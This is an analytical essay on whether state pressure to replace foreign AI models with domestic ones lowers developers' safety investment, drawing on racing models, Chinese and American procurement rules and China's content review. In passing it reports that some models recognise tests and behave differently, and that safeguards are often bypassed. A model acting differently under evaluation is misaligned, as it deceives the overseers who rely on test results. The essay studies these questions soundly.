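# Does pressure to replace foreign AI models with domestic ones erode safety investment?

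## What is domestic substitution in AI, and what would show that it erodes safety investment?

Domestic substitution means replacing foreign technology with domestic technology to meet state policy, not only because of price or quality. In artificial intelligence (AI), the policy can apply to chips, to the software engineers use to build models, and to the models themselves, especially the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. China has gone furthest. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from a German institute that studies China, describes it as arguably the first country to try to develop all of these at home. Some Europeans now say they want to do the same. A developer under pressure to replace a foreign product may put less effort into finding and reducing the harm its own model can do. This is hard to establish, because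 a model can be unsafe even if its developer spent heavily on safety, and a developer may spend little on safety for reasons unrelated to substitution.

Chinese officials seldom use the phrase "domestic substitution" in formal documents. Trivium China's *Shenzhen doubles down on chip substitution* (2026) describes Shenzhen's explicit call for it in car chips in February 2026 as rare, since policymakers usually prefer softer words such as "self-sufficiency". At a Politburo session in April 2025, Xi Jinping spoke of an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software.

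The main Chinese programme is Xinchuang, which moves state bodies and key industries to domestic hardware and software. According to World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips*, it sped up in government purchasing around 2020 and spread to finance, energy and telecommunications after 2022. Processor figures suggest how much the policy adds to what buyers would choose anyway. Domestic processors hold about 20% of the whole Chinese market, but Sinolytics' *CPU self-sufficiency* puts their share of the public sector's desktop purchases in 2025 at 61%. The gap is very large, but it is only a rough measure of the policy's effect because the two figures cover different mixes of machines.

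### Technonationalism and AI sovereignty

The policy reflects technonationalism, the view that a nation's security and standing depend on controlling key technologies at home. Feigenbaum (2019), in *In Asia, Disruptive Technonationalism Returns*, observed that technonationalists "take on faith that economic policies must have strategic underpinnings", and he found them in Washington as well as Beijing. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 supports his observation about Washington. It set aside $52 billion for domestic chipmaking and, as Luo and Van Assche (2023) note in *The rise of techno-geopolitical uncertainty*, bars companies that take the money from any major expansion of chipmaking in China for ten years without official approval. Because the American government is technonationalist too, American AI labs are an imperfect comparison group for Chinese ones.

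AI sovereignty is a looser term than domestic substitution. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines it as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) distinguishes strong sovereignty, in which every essential input (data, computing power, talent, energy) is domestic, from weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies may control some inputs. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) rejects self-sufficiency as the goal and requires only that a state keep real choices among suppliers.

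On that last reading, a country can seek sovereignty without any substitution. Singapore's national AI programme chose to build its flagship language model on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models. This gives Singapore some control over how the model works and where it runs, but the country still relies on foreign technology. Only the stronger versions of sovereignty create pressure to substitute, where a developer gains customers because of its nationality.

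### Why governments want it

The fear of being cut off has the best evidence behind it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) records that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Europeans had long talked of an American "kill switch", and Fortune (2026) reported that the order confirmed some of their worst fears. Washington lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according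 to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The order therefore strengthened the case for substitution abroad, but it also led an American lab to do extra safety work.

China experienced this earlier, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, blocked Chinese developers from connecting their software to its models. MERICS noted in 2024 that Chinese companies rushed to offer those developers discounts.

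Espionage is a second fear, which officials tend to treat as part of data protection. When a model runs on a foreign company's servers, whatever users type into it goes to those servers. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) writes that governments are motivated partly by the belief that only domestic suppliers can keep data adequately protected and under local control, and partly by pressure from business leaders who want foreign competitors held back.

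Governments often state their industrial ambitions openly. China's State Council published a plan to cultivate two or three "globally influential" AI companies. The European Union announced a €200 billion AI investment programme in 2025, and *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026) places it among several European projects with sovereignty as a stated purpose.

Another reason to replace foreign models is to control content. A foreign model could be cheap, reliable and private and still give answers about politics that Chinese rules forbid. China requires a review of whether a model's outputs obey those rules before the model is released to the public. According to MERICS, leading Western language models were "quickly banned", which left domestic developers without their strongest competitors in the home market. Aaronson finds that China defends its digital sovereignty on grounds of both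 social stability and national security, whereas the United States, Canada and the European Union mainly cite national security.

### Some technical terms, and how the present scene came about

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The training data and code usually stay private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its servers and customers send requests there, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut off abusers.

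Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, openly used its own R1 model to train smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and on Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta. The practice becomes contentious when the model supplying the outputs belongs to a foreign competitor that has not agreed to it.

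Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers increasingly layer them, building some in during training, adding others around the model at deployment, and monitoring it afterwards. But the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

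In October 2022, a month before the launch of ChatGPT, the United States imposed export controls limiting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes the two events as a double shock to Chinese developers. Many Chinese labs began by building on Llama. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Its ability and efficiency startled investors so much that the American chip company Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. R1 made it plausible that a Chinese model could replace an American one, but China still relied heavily on American chips. In 2024 Nvidia had sold more than a million of its H20 chips there, compared with 200,000 AI chips from Huawei. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, and by that November Caixin Global (2025)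 put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero, down from 95%, with Huawei and another Chinese company, Cambricon, taking its place. Purchasing rules such as Document 79, a directive to Chinese state-owned firms, and the 2026 bans on foreign models also push buyers toward domestic products.

### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment here means the staff, computing power and money a developer devotes to finding and reducing harm, and how long it is willing to delay a release for that work. Time is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in budgets, but BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an analysis of that year's full report, identifies the choice between speed to market and thorough testing as one of the hard trade-offs developers face.

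Test results show how a model behaves, which may not reflect how much its developer invested in safety. Suppose a lab assigns forty people to safeguards, delays its model by three months, and then publishes the weights. A tester could download the model, briefly retrain it to remove its refusals, and report that it will answer anything. A second lab with two people on safety and no delay could get a better report because its model picked up some refusals by training on the answers of a competitor's well-guarded model and is too weak to plan a serious cyberattack.

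Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, did worse than the strongest closed models on hacking tests run jointly by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 41 tasks built from recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest closed models did so on about twenty. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it completed 17 steps on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. These results measure skill and have no obvious connection to safety work, so they don't show that Kimi K3 is the safer model.

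The same assessment found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting the attacks. However, the assessment does not compare Chinese and American safeguards, because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to see their full ability. Good test results can also mislead. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* relays the international report's finding that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

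Disclosure, meaning the policies and test reports that a lab publishes, is different again. DeepSeek's technical report on R1 came out two days after the model, but a twelve-page safety report came out only with a later, peer-reviewed paper. Anyone assessing DeepSeek's publications in February 2025 would have missed the safety report, and its later publication does not by itself show whether DeepSeek ran the tests before or after the release. Moonshot's report on an earlier model, Kimi K2, had a section on safety evaluations from the start. That shows Moonshot did some testing, but not how many people worked on it or whether a bad result could have delayed the launch.

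### The causal question

Suppose that a Chinese lab does invest little in safety. To blame substitution, one has to ask what the same lab would have invested without the pressure. Write S₁ for its safety investment under pressure and S₀ for its investment in an otherwise similar world without it. Erosion means that S₁ is smaller than S₀. Nobody can observe S₀, and the usual shortcut is to put an American lab, with investment A, in its place. But the difference between the two labs has two parts:

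S₁ − A = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₀ − A)

The first bracket is the effect of substitution pressure. The second contains every other difference between the labs, and it could account for the whole gap. The result also depends on whether S is an amount or a share. A lab that loses half its budget and still spends 5% of it on safety has halved its safety spending without changing its priorities.

Five rival explanations belong in the second bracket, at least at first sight.

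- The lab may be behind the frontier, that is, behind the most capable models of the day. A developer whose model cannot complete a cyber attack has less reason to pay for protection against one. The fair comparison is with what the leading labs were spending when their models had the same abilities.
- It may be young or poor. Trivium China (2026) estimated in April that Chinese labs take in roughly a hundredth of their American rivals' revenue, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that text models and general assistants earn little inside China. A struggling start-up in any country might skimp on safety.
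- Open weights make misuse harder to prevent and to trace, as IISD (2026) notes in its summary of the international report. Developers in France and the United States release such models too, and they are the natural comparison.
- Ordinary commercial competition rewards speed everywhere. It also shapes decisions that may look like national policy: Baidu, whose chief executive had been a prominent defender of closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025, and Meinhardt and colleagues attribute such moves partly to the success of rivals' open models.
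- The national regulator may care about other harms. China opened a filing system for recommendation algorithms in August 2022, two months before the American chip controls, and MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the later licensing of language models back to it. A lab could employ a large staff to satisfy content review and do almost nothing about frontier risks, the severe harms from highly capable models such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. That could happen just as well in a China that welcomed foreign models.

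Two of these depend partly on substitution. Trivium China argues that Beijing, by keeping out Nvidia's H200 chips, protects its chipmakers "at the direct expense of AI model companies", whose growth is already limited by a shortage of computing power. If so, substitution causes part of the labs' poverty, and comparing only equally poor labs would hide that effect. Similarly, the Chinese government has long encouraged open-source technology to reduce dependence on foreign companies, although DeepSeek seems to have achieved its early success with little or no direct state support.

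Better evidence would come from following one lab over time. If its safety team shrank or its testing period shortened soon after a purchasing mandate took effect, while similar labs outside the mandate made no such cuts, the case for erosion would be fairly strong. Internal records showing that managers dropped tests to meet a state customer's deadline would make it stronger. It would also help to compare labs with different exposure to the policy. At least 72 local government agencies in China had adopted versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025, according to a report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite, while other Chinese labs depend increasingly on customers abroad. If substitution erodes safety investment, the effect should appear first in the labs that depend on state demand. If those labs invest as much as the exporters, or more, the poor test results of Chinese models would need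 another explanation.

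## Why might pressure to substitute lower safety spending, and why might it raise it?

In most mathematical models of AI races, competition pushes developers to skimp on safety. Pressure to substitute need not have the same effect, because it changes the competition. A ban on foreign AI removes a rival, which could let a domestic lab be more careful, but a deadline for catching up with foreign labs makes it harder to spend time on testing.

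### The original racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability *c* at random between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so each unit of safety slows a team by one unit. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

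Once a team wins, only its safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is that team's "enmity" towards its rivals. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

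The authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by deviating alone. The simplest case has *n* teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. Suppose one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

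*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at total safety if that number is above 1. With μ and *e* both set to 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and disaster follows half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity makes two teams perfectly safe and cuts the risk with five to 60%.

Knowing more about capabilities usually raises the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks with safety. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give a disaster risk of zero when no team knows any capability, even its own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when all capabilities are public. Adding teams raises the risk when capabilities are either wholly unknown or wholly public. When each team knows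 only its own and capability counts for a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team that takes risks with safety is then less likely to come first.

### Safe developers as slow developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) turns the single choice into a race of many rounds. Safe developers pay a cost each round and move at speed 1, while unsafe developers pay nothing and move at a higher speed, *v*. Developers earn a modest income each round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. An unsafe developer runs a risk *p* of a setback that wipes out its winnings, and it earns nothing in any round in which it is caught. Players tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than calculate an equilibrium.

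When the prize is large and close, it outweighs everything else. If all developers are unsafe, they finish *v* times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so they would all be better off safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads by itself only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where all developers would do better being safe but become unsafe anyway. More competitors make the zone wider.

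In a long race, by contrast, where the income from each round outweighs the prize for finishing first, safe strategies prevail. The chance of getting caught acting unsafely then matters more than speed. If the real risk is small, developers can even be more cautious than is good for society.

### What a state changes

The race modelled by Armstrong and his co-authors has no government. The model by Han's team includes only a fixed chance of detection, which they describe as a simple form of regulation. In both models, nobody guarantees buyers, sets a delivery date or decides how severely to punish a failure. A substitution policy can do all three, and these measures push safety spending in different directions.

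Guaranteed buyers could raise safety spending if they support only a few firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that fewer rivals mean more safety among firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Giving each firm more resources can raise or lower the risk, depending on how many firms there are. With few firms, the extra money can improve safety because developers can then pay for both safety and new capability, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The protected-market argument is therefore strongest for a handful of national champions with steady income from the state. Their guaranteed orders resemble the income from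 each round in the many-round race, which encourages caution.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of the racing between labs comes from the contest for commercial leadership. He models three labs going through a "takeoff period", from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule on research effort. The contest accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between the two cases in his main scenario and 44% in a less dangerous one. The rest arises because each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. These figures are illustrative, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research.

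His scenario, however, suggests that taking more time improves safety more than devoting more computing power to it. The racing labs give 5% of their computing power to safety. Forcing all of them to give 25% lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while the common rule, which makes them take their time, lowers it to about 4%. If these figures are even roughly right, a protected lab that hires more safety staff but releases models just as fast gains little safety.

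There are several reasons to doubt that a ban on foreign models would provide this protection.

- Domestic rivals remain. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Baidu can all compete for the customers that an American lab leaves behind, and the prospect of guaranteed demand may attract others.
- The ban removes the foreign lab from a market. It doesn't remove it from the race to build the most capable AI, so a lab that cares mainly about that race has the same rivals as before.
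- Technonationalism may increase enmity. In the simplest version of the 2013 model only the product *e* × *n* matters. Suppose a ban reduces five teams to four but the hostility behind it raises *e* from 0.5 to 0.7. The product goes up from 2.5 to 2.8, and with μ at 1 the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 64%.
- A sheltered firm may suffer less when its product fails, because its customers have nowhere else to go.

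The last of these seems to me the most serious, and some theory supports it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares a monopolist with two competing firms, each deciding whether to release an AI now or test it further. Competition can cause premature release, because the first firm to market wins a larger share. It can also cause delay, when each firm waits to learn from the other's mistakes. But a monopolist can get the timing wrong too. Its interests match society's only if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its own profit. A monopolist that pays for very little of the harm will tend to release too soon, even without a rival.

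### Deadlines and catching up

A deadline works against safety even in a market with one supplier. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains why, using the example of a lab that has promised both to keep risk below a ceiling and to finish on time. Because nobody knows in advance how productive safety research will be, a rule that fixes the dates has to let the risk vary, and the risk can be fixed only if the length of the delay is allowed to vary.

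In Gan's numerical scenario, the final AI would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. That would take at least 17 of the 30 months before the deadline, even if the lab devoted all its computing power to it. If safety research is only half as productive as assumed, the lab cannot meet both the deadline and the safety limit. Gan's deadline comes from fear that a foreign rival will overtake the leader, but a ministry's delivery date would create the same conflict. If the ministry can check whether the lab delivers on time but not how dangerous the AI is, the lab would probably meet the deadline and accept the risk.

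Substitution programmes also concern labs that are behind, or at least labs whose government thinks they are. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that both lose everything if the more advanced one gets too far ahead of what safety research can handle. When that danger is high enough, the firms restrain themselves without government orders, but not equally. The leader pauses at a distance it considers tolerable, while the follower races until it catches up.

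In that game, only the most advanced AI creates any danger, so the follower's haste does no direct harm. This assumption fits loss of control at the frontier better than it fits misuse. If the leader's AI has working safeguards and the follower's has none, the follower's AI can add to the danger of a cyber attack even though it is less advanced.

Limited experimental evidence suggests that people who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a race. In each round, players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied the race. The researchers capped that chance at 10%, 60% or 90%. They had expected people to play more safely at 90% than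 at 60%, but found no difference. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move when their opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to choose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead.

I put limited weight on this evidence. The finding about race position came from an exploratory analysis of 338 people after the planned tests failed, and its main estimate is statistically significant in one version of the full regression (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The volunteers also didn't have to answer to boards, regulators or customers. Still, it is direct evidence about behaviour, which the theoretical work cannot provide.

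### An illustrative contract

The opposing effects are easier to compare with numbers. The ones below are invented, and only the way they move matters.

A developer is bidding for a state contract worth 100. It will release its AI whether or not it wins the contract, and safety work costs 10 in either case. If it releases an unsafe AI, it has a 20% chance of losing *L* through lawsuits, penalties or lost customers. Safety work removes that risk but takes time, which makes the developer less likely to win.

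In the first case, a foreign rival is also bidding. Without safety work, the developer wins 60% of the time and expects 0.60 × 100 − 0.20 × *L*, or 60 − 0.2*L*. With safety work, it wins 45% of the time and expects 0.45 × 100 − 10 = 35. Safety work is worthwhile if 35 is more than 60 − 0.2*L*, so *L* must exceed 25 / 0.2 = 125. The table repeats the calculation with the rival banned, and then with both the ban and a tight deadline.

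| Situation | Chance of winning without safety work | Chance with it | Expected value without | Expected value with | Safety work pays if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign rival present | 60% | 45% | 60 − 0.2*L* | 45 − 10 = 35 | 25 / 0.2 = 125 |
| Rival banned | 80% | 78% | 80 − 0.2*L* | 78 − 10 = 68 | 12 / 0.2 = 60 |
| Rival banned, tight deadline | 80% | 40% | 80 − 0.2*L* | 40 − 10 = 30 | 50 / 0.2 = 250 |

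A developer facing a possible loss of 100 would skip the safety work while the foreign rival was bidding, do it once the government banned the rival, and skip it again if the government also set the deadline. The same policy document could easily contain both the ban and the deadline.

The decision depends on how many percentage points safety work takes off the developer's chance of winning (15 with the rival, 2 without it and 40 under the deadline), not on how high that chance is overall. Safety work is worthwhile if *L* exceeds (10 + the points lost) / 0.2. If a ban made the developer more likely to win but safety work still lowered its chance by 15 points, perhaps because a determined domestic competitor had replaced the foreign one, the threshold would stay at 125.

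The state also influences *L*, which rises if officials cancel contracts after a failure and falls if they cover failures up to protect a national champion. Suppose the true loss is 110 and protection lets the developer escape half of it. The remaining 55 is below even the lower threshold of 60, so the ban does nothing for safety. A purchasing rule that excluded bids without safety work could avoid this problem, because the developer would have no chance of winning by skipping it. A chip shortage could also undermine the result by raising the cost of safety work above 10.

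### Does safety work really cost speed?

All of this rests on the assumption that careful developers are slower. The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, thinks this is mostly wrong. He rejects the belief, common in Washington and to a lesser extent in Beijing, that governments must drop safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that well-designed oversight delays developers little and may even save them time. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. After reforms to American drug approval, the median review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data comes from cut the time to clear outside data for use by 58%.

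These examples show that good procedures are faster than bad ones, but not that a check takes less time than no check, which is the comparison a hurried developer makes. They also mostly concern regulation, rather than a lab's own decision to spend three months attacking its product before release.

Abiri also reports some evidence against his own position. Baidu had to delay Ernie Bot for about six months while Chinese regulators completed a mandatory security assessment, although he adds that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. Six months is a long time by his own figures, because the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in the thirteen months to February 2025.

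If he is right that safety work slows a developer only slightly, the racing models differ on how much that would help. In the 2013 model it helps a great deal. With five teams, full enmity and public capabilities, the risk of disaster is 83% when total safety sets a team back by the whole range of ability between teams (μ = 1), and 22% when it sets a team back by a tenth of that range.

In the many-round race, even a slight slowdown from behaving safely creates a dilemma, because the faster developer takes the entire prize. If unsafe developers are only 5% faster, safe behaviour would be better for everyone once the risk of a setback passes about 5%, but it spreads without intervention only when the risk is above 68%. The range between these two thresholds is wider than it was when unsafe developers were 50% faster. It disappears only if they have no speed advantage, in which case safe and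 unsafe developers finish together and share the prize.

The contract example lies between these two. With no time penalty, the threshold for *L* is 10 / 0.2 = 50 in every row of the table, so neither the ban nor the deadline affects safety work. Abiri's argument, if it holds, therefore weakens both the case that substitution erodes safety and the case that protection improves it. It is most believable for work that a lab can do during training, and least believable for holding back a finished model so that testers can look for dangers, because the delay is then the safety measure itself.

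## Do procurement rules and bans on foreign models ask suppliers for safety?

Purchasing rules could force suppliers to do safety work by excluding those that skip it. China and the United States have both pushed public bodies away from each other's technology since 2022, but almost none of their rules do this. Officials mostly ask where a product comes from and where its data goes. China reviews models rigorously before the public can use them, but reviewers focus mainly on political and social content and rarely on frontier risks.

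### Document 79 and Xinchuang

The best-known Chinese rule is Document 79, from the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees China's state-owned companies. Lin (2024) reported in *China Intensifies Push to 'Delete America' From Its Technology* that SASAC issued it in September 2022 and gave state companies in finance, energy and other sectors until 2027 to replace the foreign software in their IT systems. Officials let senior executives read the directive but not copy it. Companies must report quarterly on their progress in replacing foreign software for email, human resources and business management.

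Outsiders cannot check this account against the original. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the public text of a SASAC notice with the same number and year, the *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises*. CSET points out that this text doesn't mention removing foreign software. In it, SASAC asks state firms to measure themselves against the world's best companies and to innovate more in-house. It may be a different document, because it refers to the "spirit of the 20th Party Congress", which met in October 2022, a month after the date Lin gives for the directive. The 2027 deadline therefore rests on Lin's unnamed sources.

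The purchasing records that Lin describes are consistent with this account. In 2018 the customs office in the port city of Ningbo asked for servers with Intel processors from brands such as Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. In 2023 it asked for Chinese servers with Huawei chips. The share of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's revenue that came from China fell from 14.1% in 2018 to 4% in 2023.

Xinchuang, the wider programme, also uses approved lists and price preferences. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state body, publishes lists of processors, operating systems and databases that it rates "secure and reliable". Under a State Council notice in force since January 2026, public buyers deduct 20% from the price of goods made in China when comparing bids.

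As Lin describes it, Document 79's only criterion is where software comes from. It does not seem to set a standard for quality, since state firms bought Chinese substitutes that were sometimes worse than the foreign originals. Lin's list covers ordinary office software and does not include language models. A foreign model built into an email or personnel system would presumably have to be removed with that system, but a Chinese replacement would satisfy the directive whether or not anyone had tested it for safety.

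### The warnings about Claude Code

Chinese authorities began targeting foreign AI tools directly in the summer of 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI supports users in mainland China, but many Chinese developers reach their models through relay services, which pass their requests along. In June the Ministry of State Security warned that these services could leak data, breach privacy and move information across the border without permission, as The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reported.

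The next warning concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and fixing software. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* traces the warning to an April 2026 release in which Anthropic quietly included code to identify Chinese users. Anthropic said the code was meant to guard against distillation. According to The News' *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the company told the news agency AFP that the code checked the device's time zone and whether a request came through a domain linked to an unsupported region or a known problem customer.

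On 8 July the operators of a vulnerability database under China's industry ministry called this a backdoor and warned that Claude Code could send a user's location and identity markers to remote servers without consent. The Standard's *China issues backdoor security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 were affected and that users were officially advised to uninstall them or upgrade to a version without the code. The operators were therefore checking data flows, and an American product could pass once its maker had fixed the fault.

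Alibaba was stricter, and it acted before the ministry did. Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) reported on 3 July that employees would have to stop using the tools a week later. Yicai's *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code* adds that the company recommended its own coding platform, Qoder, as the replacement. Alibaba had both a security reason and a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. Both the ministry's platform and Alibaba based their case on the hidden code, not on how readily Claude Code would help an attacker or whether Qoder would do any better.

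### The American measures

The American order against DeepSeek is closer to a test of origin alone than the Chinese warning about Claude Code is. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed it on 24 July 2026 but did not disclose it until October (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026). It requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have. Its legal basis is a 2018 act on the security of federal supply chains (Farrell, *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*, 2026). Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek (IANS, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

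Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes DHS's reasons for the order. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence services wide access to private companies' infrastructure, so those services could obtain whatever an American official typed into the app. Security researchers had also found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. DHS added that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

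Most of these reasons concern data flows, but the order also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek's models. If an American company downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, prompts need not go to China, and the flaws in the iPhone app are irrelevant. Only the remark about malware applies to such a product, and DHS described malware as a possibility.

Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. They had to give a compelling reason, such as damage to a critical mission, and propose other protections. Exceptions depend on the agency's difficulties, and DeepSeek cannot qualify for one by passing a safety test. If the 60 days ran from the date on the order, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. The order may have little practical effect. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back* (2026) counts 102 agencies under the order and reports no public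 sign that any was using DeepSeek.

The suspension of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 had a different basis. Fable is a version of Mythos that Anthropic made safe for general release. According to Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026), the US government had learned that users could get around Fable's safeguards, which might give adversaries the more powerful hacking tools in Mythos. Anthropic could reduce this frontier risk, and as described earlier, the Commerce Department lifted the order after the company added safeguards. However, the order was an export control based on users' nationality, so it put no pressure on Chinese suppliers to test anything. It may also have set an example. By July, Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026) reported that Beijing might restrict foreigners' use of China's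 best models.

### What a Chinese developer must pass before public release

China's content review is separate from the substitution rules and requires much more of developers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, oversees the review, which ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes as having roughly five steps.

1. The developer works out whether it has to file. The duty covers any generative AI service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which in practice means tools open to the public.
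2. It writes a safety assessment of more than 100 pages, explaining where its training data came from and how it protects the system.
3. It compiles a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords in 31 categories of risk, including political sensitivity, violence and discrimination.
4. It runs the model on a bank of 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to sensitive questions and refuse forbidden ones, but it must not turn away too many ordinary requests.
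5. It submits the material and waits two to five months. A developer that fails may have to start again, and then a launch can slip by as much as a year.

The wait in the last step is much longer than the few weeks that most leading Chinese models needed, according to Abiri. Small developers may have a harder time because the CAC applies the same requirements to a five-person start-up as to Alibaba. Of the more than 6,000 entries on the register, Alibaba has 67 and DeepSeek has three, counting both products and algorithms.

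To see how small companies cope, ChinaTalk's writer posed as a student start-up that had adapted Alibaba's Qwen model. Sellers on Taobao, China's largest shopping site, offered to handle the filing for between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan, about $2,000 to $11,000. One promised to write all the documents in 15 working days while the students improved the model, and to give a full refund if the regulator rejected the filing. Under that arrangement, people who did not build the model describe its safety. A developer that passes can often recover the cost, because many local governments offer grants or cheap computing power only to companies that have filed. Some of these awards run to millions of yuan, although companies usually have to meet other conditions.

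Larger firms sell more substantial services. RealAI attacks clients' models to find weaknesses and monitors them after release, and it publishes research on loss of control. The developer Zhipu says it uses a service from the internet company NetEase to check its models for dangerous capabilities before release. But the size of this market is uncertain. RealAI wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how many customers it had. BotSmart, which sells tests of "ideological alignment", expects China's AI safety market to grow 22.3% a year, from 89 billion yuan in 2024 to 242 billion in 2028. ChinaTalk distrusts the forecast, and the figures don't match, since growth at that rate would bring the total to only about 199 billion yuan by 2028.

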